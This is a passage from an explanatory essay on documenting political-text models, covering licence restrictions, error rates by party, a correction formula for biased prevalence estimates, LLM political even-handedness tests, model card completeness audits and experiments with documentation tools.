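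The model has not been tested on parties outside the United States. Anyone who plans to use it on another country's parties should first have at least two people who know that country's politics label 300 texts from each party, and compare their labels with the model's.

Ruled out at any accuracy: inferring the politics of an identifiable person who neither holds nor seeks public office.

Whether to make an exception for politicians is a matter of judgement. It would allow the audits of policy makers that Volf and Simko have in mind, and voters have a fair interest in whether a senator's speeches match her campaign. But a candidate for a village council is a private citizen most of the week. Estimating voters' leanings is even more contested. American campaigns routinely do this to decide whose doors to knock on, so a developer who rules it out should expect objections and give reasons.

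### What a licence adds

An out-of-scope entry in a model card is only a request to users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) separates three things often grouped together as transparency. A model card gives information, an acceptable use policy sets out what users may and may not do, and a licence can make those limits legally binding. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues found an acceptable use policy for only 21.2 percent, while 61.4 percent had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

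A permissive licence can allow uses that the model card rules out. Apache 2.0 grants everyone broad rights to use, change and share the model and does not allow limits on use, so a user could ignore the card and still comply with the licence. Putting a usage policy on a separate web page may not help much. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no real notice of. Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the 500, have a permissive licence and a usage policy, but neither the cards nor the licences mention the policy.

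A licence with use restrictions permits people to use a model only if they respect those restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models and the "responsible AI licences" that BigScience wrote for its model BLOOM and others work this way. The developer of a political-leaning classifier could include the term "You may not use the model to infer the political opinions of an identifiable person", and require anyone who shares a modified version to keep it. The developer would then have grounds to tell a violator to stop. Perhaps more usefully, a company's lawyers would have a reason to read the restrictions before the company deployed the model.

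Enforcement is doubtful, though. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think it rather unlikely that copyright covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers also have few ways to see what people do with a downloaded model, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. The people affected usually can't enforce the licence because they aren't a party to it. And under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence that restricts fields of use isn't open source, so some developers won't use one.

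The licence should not ban uses just because they are untested. If it banned using the model on German text, nobody could lawfully test whether the model works on such text.

### Error rates by party, country and period

Readers also need to know where a model makes mistakes when people use it as intended. Volf and Simko's final model has an average score of 87, but it is right 99.8 percent of the time on podcast descriptions, which have only two possible labels, and only 58 percent of the time on one collection of short news texts.

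They also tested other people's classifiers, including DistilBERT-PoliticalBias, which had an F1 score of 82 on the GPT-4 statements it was trained on but only 17 on the news articles that Baly and colleagues collected. A model that gave every article the same label would also average 17, because it would score 50 for that label and 0 for the other two. If a developer published only the 82, the figure would be accurate, but a newspaper that relied on it would get worthless labels.

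For a toxicity scorer, reporting errors "by party" could mean grouping comments by the party the commenter supports or by the party the comment is about. A model might treat both parties' supporters alike and still be more likely to flag insults aimed at one party. The developer should state which grouping the figures use, and ideally report both.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the toxicity scorer on template sentences that differ only in an identity term. Version 1 did badly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. A developer could do the same with "I vote Labour" and "I vote Conservative", where any difference in score must come from the party's name. Templates are short and artificial, so the developer also needs to test the system on real comments.

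Error rates should be reported for periods divided by political events, such as changes of government, rather than by calendar year. A party that moves from opposition into government starts defending policies instead of attacking them, and a classifier may handle one kind of speech better than the other. If a model flags too many speeches as negative whenever the speaker's party is in opposition, its error rates for two parties that alternated in office over ten years could be identical. Only a table of error rates by party and period would reveal the problem.

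Each further division of the texts leaves fewer in each group. Two parties, three countries and four periods make 24 groups. If a group has 100 harmless comments and the model wrongly flags five, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report confidence intervals like this one wherever possible. Developers should also report the number of texts in each group, and leave a table cell empty if its rate would be based on only a dozen comments.

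### How unequal errors create a false gap

Unequal false-positive rates can make two parties look different when they aren't, as in the earlier example of sentences on immigration, and a formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the true share of texts with some property, such as toxicity, and q the share that the model measures. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of toxic texts that the model flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then:

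q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

Suppose 10 percent of comments by each party's supporters are toxic, and the model detects 80 percent of the toxic comments in each group. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent for party A but 15 percent for party B, perhaps because B's supporters use a dialect or slang that the annotators found rude.

- Party A: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5 percent
- Party B: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 21.5 percent

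Supporters of A and B post toxic comments at the same rate, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the model. A journalist with these totals would write that B's supporters post 72 percent more toxic comments than A's. The gap equals the difference between the false-positive rates (10 points) times the share of harmless comments (0.90), so it is largest when toxic comments are rare. If only 1 percent of comments were toxic, the model would label 5.75 percent of comments from A's supporters and 15.65 percent from B's as toxic.

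The consequences for individual commenters are just as uneven. Among the comments the model flags, 36 percent of those from party A and 63 percent of those from party B are harmless.

### Undoing the error, and when that fails

If the developer publishes both rates for each party, a reader can rearrange the formula:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

- Party A: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10 percent
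- Party B: (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 10 percent

This correction removes the gap, and a reader can make it without access to the model or the comments. Overall error rates would not have been enough. If the test set had equal numbers from both parties, the card would list an overall false-positive rate of 10 percent. Correcting both totals with that rate gives 3.6 percent for A and 16.4 percent for B, which widens the false gap from 9 points to almost 13.

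The correction is only as accurate as the published rates. If the 15 percent for party B came from 100 harmless comments, the true rate could be between about 9 and 23 percent. The corrected share of toxic comments would then range from below zero to 17 percent, even if every other number were exact. With 1,000 harmless comments, the corrected share would range from 7 to 13 percent.

Estimates from weak models are harder to correct because the formula divides by the difference between the rates at which the model flags toxic and harmless comments. If those rates are 20 percent and 15 percent, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of toxic comments becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected share.

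The rates also have to hold for the new texts. Suppose the developer measured party B's rate of 15 percent during an election campaign, but the rate in a quieter month is 10 percent. The model would then flag 17 percent of comments by B's supporters, and a reader using the old rate would correct this to 3 percent. B's supporters would seem far more polite than A's, which is as false as the original gap. The reader could easily miss the error because 3 percent looks plausible, whereas a negative result would be obviously wrong. Changing the threshold for flagging comments also changes both rates, so the card has to state the threshold.

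The correction also cannot remove the annotators' own bias, because the formula counts a comment as "toxic" if the people who labelled the test set called it toxic. If they were too quick to condemn comments by B's supporters, the corrected figures will overstate how often those supporters post toxic comments. The correction changes only the totals and does not restore comments that moderators wrongly removed.

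Two rates are not enough for a political-leaning classifier with three labels. The developer should report how often the model gives each label to texts from each true class, which makes nine numbers per party. A reader can then solve three equations instead of one.

### Testing a chat system for even-handedness

A false-positive rate can't be calculated for an LLM's essay in favour of a wealth tax, so large developers have instead begun testing whether their models treat political sides alike. They publish the results in blog posts and in system cards, which are similar to model cards but longer, and usually accompany the release of a whole AI product. Developers are under political pressure to do this testing. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and the federal government has since begun to demand bias test results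 from its suppliers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair concern the same topic, but from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the design, explains that the prompts vary by task and by topic. Nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories, and 150 topics make 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

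- Even-handedness is whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives is whether the model acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- Refusals is how often the model declines to help.

The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A model can score well on this measure without mentioning opposing views very often. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them more than any other model, but in only 46 percent of its answers.

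OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer on its own. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Among the older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias scores by about 30 percent. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, with strongly charged liberal questions producing the most bias.

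Anthropic's and OpenAI's results aren't comparable. A model that answered ordinary questions from both political camps with equally one-sided essays could pass Anthropic's test, because the two answers match, but fail OpenAI's.

Anthropic has kept using its test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user of a position.

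In October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99 percent for three other models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. In the pages it checked, the site found no mention of how many prompt pairs were used, what graded them or the margin of error. It then ran 36 pairs, graded by a model from outside Anthropic, and two of the three Claude models passed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of 90 percent, so a test of this size can't confirm the 99 percent figure.

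### What a neutrality score does not establish

Much of the criticism concerns the grader. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, as the company defines it, and then has Claude grade the result. The company checked the grades against other models and reports that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people. However, about nine pairs in ten passed across the six models. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree about 82 percent of the time, so 92 percent is respectable but not impressive, and the human figure may be hardly better than chance.

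The graders differed most over Llama 4, the lowest-ranked model. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether the definition of bias covers such answers.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's test doesn't measure the objectivity the company talks about. The test's list of five faults supports him, because it doesn't include getting the facts wrong. Dismissing the user, amplifying the user's views and voicing opinions all concern the model's manner. Anthropic's three measures don't cover accuracy either. If a model wrote two equally polished essays, one claiming that a fair election was stolen and one denying it, the pair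 could score perfectly.

An overall score also doesn't show where the failures are. If the 98.3 percent is a share of pairs, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 of the 1,350. The score would be the same whether these failures were scattered across topics and parties or nearly all gave one party the worse answer. The design implies nine pairs per topic, so a model that was unfair every time on abortion and gun control, and fair on everything else, would score 98.7 percent. Anthropic could easily fix this by publishing the failures by topic and by disadvantaged side, the equivalent of error rates by party.

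A similar weakness affects OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because few questions are politically slanted. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 2 percent of the political ones.

The score applies to one version of a model in one configuration. In the 2025 comparison, Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. The 2026 card improves on this by reporting results with and without the prompt. But Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, so a campaign's chatbot could be openly partisan while running on a model that scored 98.3. New versions also arrive quickly.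 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor ten weeks after the September card. Scores for earlier models change from card to card because Anthropic updates the test.

A model can treat requests alike and still have a political leaning. It could write equally good essays for and against rent control, yet choose the same side whenever a user insisted on an answer. Ceron and colleagues measured that kind of leaning by asking models to take positions on policy statements. Users' impressions are separate from both properties. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. They may have been reacting to word choice or omissions, so a high score for treating requests alike wouldn't prove them wrong.

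Finally, the prompts cover only some of what people ask. Anthropic's prompts are short, single requests, mostly about US national politics, which the company lists as a limit of the test. Paired prompts suit a country with two main parties better than one with six. Single requests also can't show whether a model drifts towards the user's views over a long conversation.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations in a sample week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who asks Claude to pick among three unfamiliar candidates for county judge is relying on what it finds about them and how it weighs that information. The even-handedness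 score doesn't cover this use, so a precise intended-use statement would have to list it as untested.

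## How complete published documentation is

About two thirds of the models on Hugging Face have a model card, but few cards rule out any uses or report errors by group. Developers can upload a model without a card, and nobody reviews the cards they do write. Several research teams have read or searched large numbers of cards, but none gives separate results for political models, so readers have to infer how well those are documented from the results for models in general.

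### The baseline in 2022

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to search the cards for keywords typical of each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
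| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The sections that cards included were not always useful. Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each section by topic, and only 32.7 percent of the training sections, or about 24 percent of all cards, discussed the training data. More of the sections covered settings such as the number of training rounds. Only 8.1 percent of the sections on uses warned against misuse, while 58.2 percent described what the model was for. One developer, for example, wrote that a model generated tweets about Indian politics. A user would also need to know whose tweets it learned from and whether the developer objected to people posting its output during an election.

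The gap between sections was widening. Training sections became more common week by week, while most other sections, including limitations, became rarer.

### Reading 500 cards by hand

Keyword searches can miss information or count an empty heading as information. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues had four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The readers checked 39 fields from Hugging Face's template and marked the information in each as full, partial or missing. If they had to look for it in a linked paper, they marked it as partial, so a card that only linked to a good paper did not count as empty.

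Even so, 68 percent of the models had no information about training data, 96 percent had none about bias, risks and limitations, and 99 percent had none about out-of-scope uses. The paper's headline figure of about 80 percent lacking detailed information summarises the results for whole sections, which were 81 percent for model details, 80 percent for training and 74 percent for evaluation.

Most of these models have almost no users, as the top 100 accounted for over 99.99 percent of all downloads. Popular models tended to have fuller cards (correlation 0.62), so a typical user probably sees a better card than these percentages suggest. Some gaps would still matter to any user. In 23 percent of cases, the readers could not tell what the model's labels meant, because the model returned something like "Label0" without a key. Someone using a political leaning classifier with that problem could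 easily mistake left for right.

### Whether the reported scores are accurate

Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88 percent of developers overstated their models' performance, but their test does not support this claim. Almost none of the cards specified the test data, so the researchers tested the models on public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and counted a developer as overstating if the model scored lower there than on its card. The 88 percent also applies to at most 200 models, because about 60 percent of all the models in the study had no reported score and the researchers excluded others that used a different measure or failed to run.

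Models usually do worse on unfamiliar text, even when the original score was accurate. One of the paper's examples is a German sentiment model that did badly on English tweets. The test still shows that scores on model cards are a poor guide to how a model will do on other text, and that readers can rarely work out why from the cards.

In another test, more relevant to politics, the researchers collected comments from ten Reddit forums about Asian countries, where most of the discussion is political, and had four students label 1,000 of them. The models averaged only 0.41 on these comments, compared with an average of 0.74 on their cards. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. The students agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the models' mistakes were on comments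 that people also found hard. Even so, the scores on the cards would have badly misled anyone using them to choose a model for political comments.

### Why recent audits disagree

Later audits cover more models or more popular ones. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to convert the pages of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads into machine-readable lists of each model's components. The lists named a dataset for 39 percent of the models, limitations for 17 percent and an assessment of safety risks for 10 percent. Chae and colleagues, whose licence survey was discussed earlier, also searched the cards of the same 500 most downloaded open-weight models for words related to safety.

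| Sample | Method | Training data | Limitations or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,111 cards, 2022 | Keywords and topic sorting | About 24% | 17.4% |
| 500 sentiment models, 2024 | Four readers | 32% | 4% |
| 500 most downloaded open-weight models, 2026 | Keywords | Not counted | 75.2% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Extraction tool | 39% | 17% |

The range from 4 to 75 percent comes partly from the samples and partly from what each audit counted. Chae and colleagues counted a card if it contained any term from a broad list of risks. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, compared with 183 for harmful bias or related problems. Many of the safety sections consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no test results. The extraction tool, by contrast, probably undercounts, since it can leave a field empty when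 the information is elsewhere in the card's prose. The methods and samples behind the two figures of 17 percent are too different to show that nothing changed in four years.

Completeness figures can vary greatly with the cards sampled, so it helps to check which models a single percentage for "model cards" covers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards, while 15.4 percent of the 2022 cards had an evaluation section.

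A model's popularity is not a reliable guide to the quality of its documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80 percent and found that the popular models had longer cards, more code examples, and more links to papers and software. But the study measured features such as length and the number of tables, and did not check whether a card stated limitations or out-of-scope uses. It also excluded models smaller than 300 mebibytes, which probably removed many small text classifiers of the kind researchers use to classify political leaning.

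Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The two findings are compatible, because a long card can be mostly about how to run the model. Chae's sample also included only very popular models, so it can't be used to compare them with obscure ones.

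### Cards shrink as models are adapted

Few developers train a model from scratch. Someone who wants a stance detector usually takes an existing language model and trains it further on a few thousand labelled texts, producing what is called a derived model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found cards for 67 percent of the models, with a median length of 238 words. (The longest ran to 2.8 million words.)

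On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the derived model's. About 30 percent of derived models had cards whose wording indicated that they were generated automatically. A short card is enough for a compressed copy of a documented model, because little has changed, but not for a stance detector, whose developer has added new texts and labels that the original card can't describe. The original card may describe web data at length, while the derived model's card leaves out which election the posts came from and who labelled them.

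Restrictions on use can also disappear when developers release derived models. Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 pairs of original and derived models and found that the licences differed in 15 percent of them, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires people who share a derived model to pass on the same agreement, but developers most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not restrict uses. A user who read only the derived model's page would not know that the restrictions had existed.

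### The questions that matter for political text

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared model cards with published ethics guidelines. They compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies of cards and ten model cards. Five of the ten cards had been praised in the earlier studies, and the other five were for models trending in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the other five together covered 11.

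All ten cards had information on the quality of the data, the training or the results. None explained where, how and when the developer had obtained the training data, how a person could overrule the model, or how someone harmed by it could contest the outcome. Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate. If a quarter of all cards included a given detail, there would still be a 6 percent chance that none of ten random cards did. But half of these cards were chosen from ones that other researchers had singled out as good, which makes the gaps stronger evidence that cards in general omit this information.

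One of the ten was the card for R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. Choosing those topics and deciding what a good answer to each looked like were political decisions, and a full account of the training data would have included them.

The next table sets the questions that a reader of a political model would ask against the closest evidence from the audits.

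| Question | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the text come from? | 32% of 500 sentiment models had full or partial information on training data |
| What period does it cover? | None of ten cards explained when the developer obtained the training data |
| Who labelled it? | No field in the template |
| What were the annotators' politics? | No field in the template |
| Which uses are out of scope? | 1% of 500 sentiment models had any information |
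| How do errors differ by party? | No count, but evaluation sections mostly gave totals for the whole test set |

Like the original model card, Hugging Face's template leaves facts about annotators to the data documentation, which Hugging Face puts on a separate page called a dataset card. Readers can look up that card only if the model's page names the dataset, and Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for 39 percent of models.

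Academic papers often give more information than the cards. The papers behind the news datasets described earlier, for example, explain how the datasets' makers chose the texts or give the dates. Records may therefore exist even when a card is empty, but someone who finds the model through a search and never reads the paper will use it without seeing them.

### What large developers disclose

Cards on Hugging Face reveal little about closed systems such as ChatGPT. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers these systems by scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Two people scored each answer independently, and the companies could then dispute the results.

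Four of the index's question groups are especially relevant here. *Data acquisition* covers where the data came from, including the instructions and pay given to the people who wrote or labelled it. *Data properties* covers the data's size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can examine or rebuild it. *Usage data* covers how much people use the model and for what, and *impact* covers who the users are, including governments.

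| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 29% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 25% | 29% |

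These scores measure only disclosure, so a company earns the point whether or not its training data is balanced. None of the 100 questions is about the political content of the data or the politics of the people who labelled it, so even a perfect score would leave a reader without the facts that matter most for a system trained on political text. However, a company that doesn't disclose even the size or languages of its data is unlikely to have published the data's political make-up.

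The average total score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from harder questions. Wan and colleagues changed or replaced all but nine of them, and made several stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores. Training data scored poorly in all three editions.

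### Why fields stay empty

Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, published in 2022, gives developers a template, instructions for each field and a tool for people who don't program. The template may contribute to incomplete documentation, because software can fill in the easy parts. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section in 2022, 542 had text that matched the output of two automatic training tools word for word. Training software can also record its own settings and the final score, which helps explain why developers complete the training section most often. It can't supply information about the annotators or about uses that the developer objects to, and once the page looks finished, the developer has less reason to add it.

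A Hugging Face employee who wrote cards for 42 existing models as part of an experiment spent about 40 minutes on each. Laufer and colleagues counted roughly 613,000 models without cards. Writing cards for all of them at that rate would take about 200 years of full-time work, but most have so few users that it would hardly be worth it. For a model that people use, 40 minutes is a small part of the work of building it.

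Producing the missing facts can take far more work than writing them down. Suppose a developer wants error rates for two parties and has two people each label 300 texts from each party. At 30 seconds a text, filling in that field takes ten hours of labelling. A developer who copied labels from news outlets and has no other test data may never do this labelling.

Other facts can no longer be recovered. Nobody can now ask the crowdworkers who labelled the hate speech tweets about their politics. The developer of a derived model can't describe the original training data if the first developer never did, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way that they have trained a model on another model's output. Large companies can also lack information, as IBM and Writer told the index that they don't have some information about usage because their customers run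 the models.

Some gaps are deliberate. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could make them easier to sue. Companies may also want to keep information about computing power from competitors. In Europe, a developer might leave out annotators' politics because of data protection law. Puhlfürß and colleagues add that developers may see model cards as marketing, which would explain why strengths get more space than limitations.

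Companies can still disclose information despite these pressures. IBM met all 34 of the index's requirements on data, computing and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. Disclosure may have been easier for IBM because its model was fairly small, costing about $10 million in total, and because it sells to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers. The three highest scorers all sell to businesses, although one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency did not suit such firms.

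The lack of a reviewer may matter more than any of this. A journal can reject a paper that has no limitations section, but Liang and colleagues point out that model cards go through no such process. When the index's researchers requested reports directly from the companies in 2024, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The companies evidently had this information and were willing to release it when asked.

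Participation in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was voluntary, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers used public information to score six of the companies that sent no report, and left out the other ten, which included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia.

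## Whether documentation changes how systems are built and used

In small experiments, a documentation tool led some developers to write about ethics, and engineers with a datasheet raised ethical problems sooner than those without one. None of these experiments followed a system into use. The best record of what people do with a documented model over many years concerns Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026.

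### What developers write when a tool prompts them

Hugging Face labels every model's front page "Model Card" and offers lessons in writing one. To see whether this makes a difference, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked the documentation of 132 models against 22 yes-or-no questions. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the documentation of GitHub models that never mentioned model cards. Documentation from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen to write a model card, covered more. This doesn't show that the format helped, because developers who choose to write a model card probably care more about documentation to begin with.

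Random assignment avoids this problem. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, with a short description of each and links to good examples. It warns about empty sections when the writer exports the card. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so that a writer who changes the code can find the text to update.

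The researchers randomly split 16 data scientists into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone received an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Two noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third described the model's sensitive features and its likely impact on two groups of people. This result is statistically weak, because if the tool made no difference and three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, all three would have been in the DocML group one time in ten.

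DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The eight people with the tool together corrected nine of the 24 planted contradictions, and the eight without it corrected ten. It did help people keep the card consistent with the notebook. Six of the eight with DocML did so, whereas six of the eight without it edited the card but left the matching notes in the notebook unchanged.

Bhat and colleagues concede that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. At work, a reminder might have more effect, since developers may have forgotten that model cards exist, or less, since people learn to click past warnings. The experiment also measured only what participants wrote, and a developer could note that a model uses race without changing the model.

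Interviews can help explain what developers find difficult. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from datasheets for datasets. But interviews without a comparison group can't show what the same people would have done without a datasheet.

### What readers notice

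Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested readers of documentation rather than writers. She asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a system for a chain of jewellery stores that would detect faces on security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and predict "suspicious behavior". All the engineers received the same 171 photographs, of which 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed people who looked white. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd had them think aloud for about 25 minutes and then interviewed them, asking directly about ethics only at the end.

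| | With datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an ethical problem while working | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |

The gap between 64 and 33 percent is large, but the study had so few people that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15 percent of the time. If the true gap is that size, a new study would need about 40 people in each group to detect it reliably.

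Other details make an effect more believable. Ten of the eleven engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement, and the one who didn't was also the only one who never mentioned an ethical problem. Of the seven who raised a problem unprompted, four did so while reading the datasheet. One of these four asked how the photographs had been sampled, then immediately brought up racial bias in image processing. Another engineer skimmed much of the datasheet, saying "don't care", but admitted to feeling uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed the impact on the people photographed.

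The datasheet made some problems easier to notice by stating that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the subjects might not have agreed to publication. A real developer might leave out both facts. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias.

By the end of the interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named a problem too. They evidently knew about such problems but hadn't thought they were part of the task. Asking "Do you see any legal or ethical issues?" at a project meeting might therefore achieve much of what the datasheet did, with very little effort. However, engineers who are worried about consent still can't check whether it was given if nobody has told them where the photographs came from.

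Boyd also recorded what the engineers proposed to do, which is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring a changed decision. The four who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet. One engineer without it considered stopping the project. None of the engineers had to carry out a plan or defend it to a client.

A datasheet can also reassure people. One engineer took its existence as a sign that others had already discussed the concerns about the data. That engineer still read it critically, but a busier one might not have.

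### What readers misunderstand

Readers can use a model card only if they can tell what the model does, and many people with no training in machine learning cannot. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree in machine learning, and showed them the Hugging Face documentation for a popular model that classifies text as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly said they were guessing.

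Part of the trouble was that the information was split between two cards, one for the original language model and one for the version trained on sentiment. Anyone who adapts a language model to detect stance will create the same split. The vocabulary also caused trouble. One analyst took "bias" to be a technical term related to overfitting, a kind of training error, and saw no connection with discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended.

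Crisan and colleagues had designed a replacement with help from ten experts. It opens with a plain summary of the task, hides technical detail until the reader asks for it, and warns when a test group is small. Readers can also type their own sentences and see how the model labels them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the replacement easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

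These are opinions about a prototype that its designers had just demonstrated. All the analysts saw the ordinary card first, so they had already spent some time working out what the model was before they saw the new one. Many of the improvements they liked, such as the summary and the warnings, need no interactivity and would be easy to add to an ordinary card. Even the new design did little to encourage discussion of ethics. It included ready-made test sentences about sensitive groups, but only four analysts said these might start a discussion.

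The first failure matters most. If a newspaper's data team can't tell whether a model detects support for a policy or just a cheerful tone, a careful table of error rates by party won't help. For example, the sentence "I am delighted that this dreadful bill has failed" has a cheerful tone but opposes the bill.

### Downloads after a card appears

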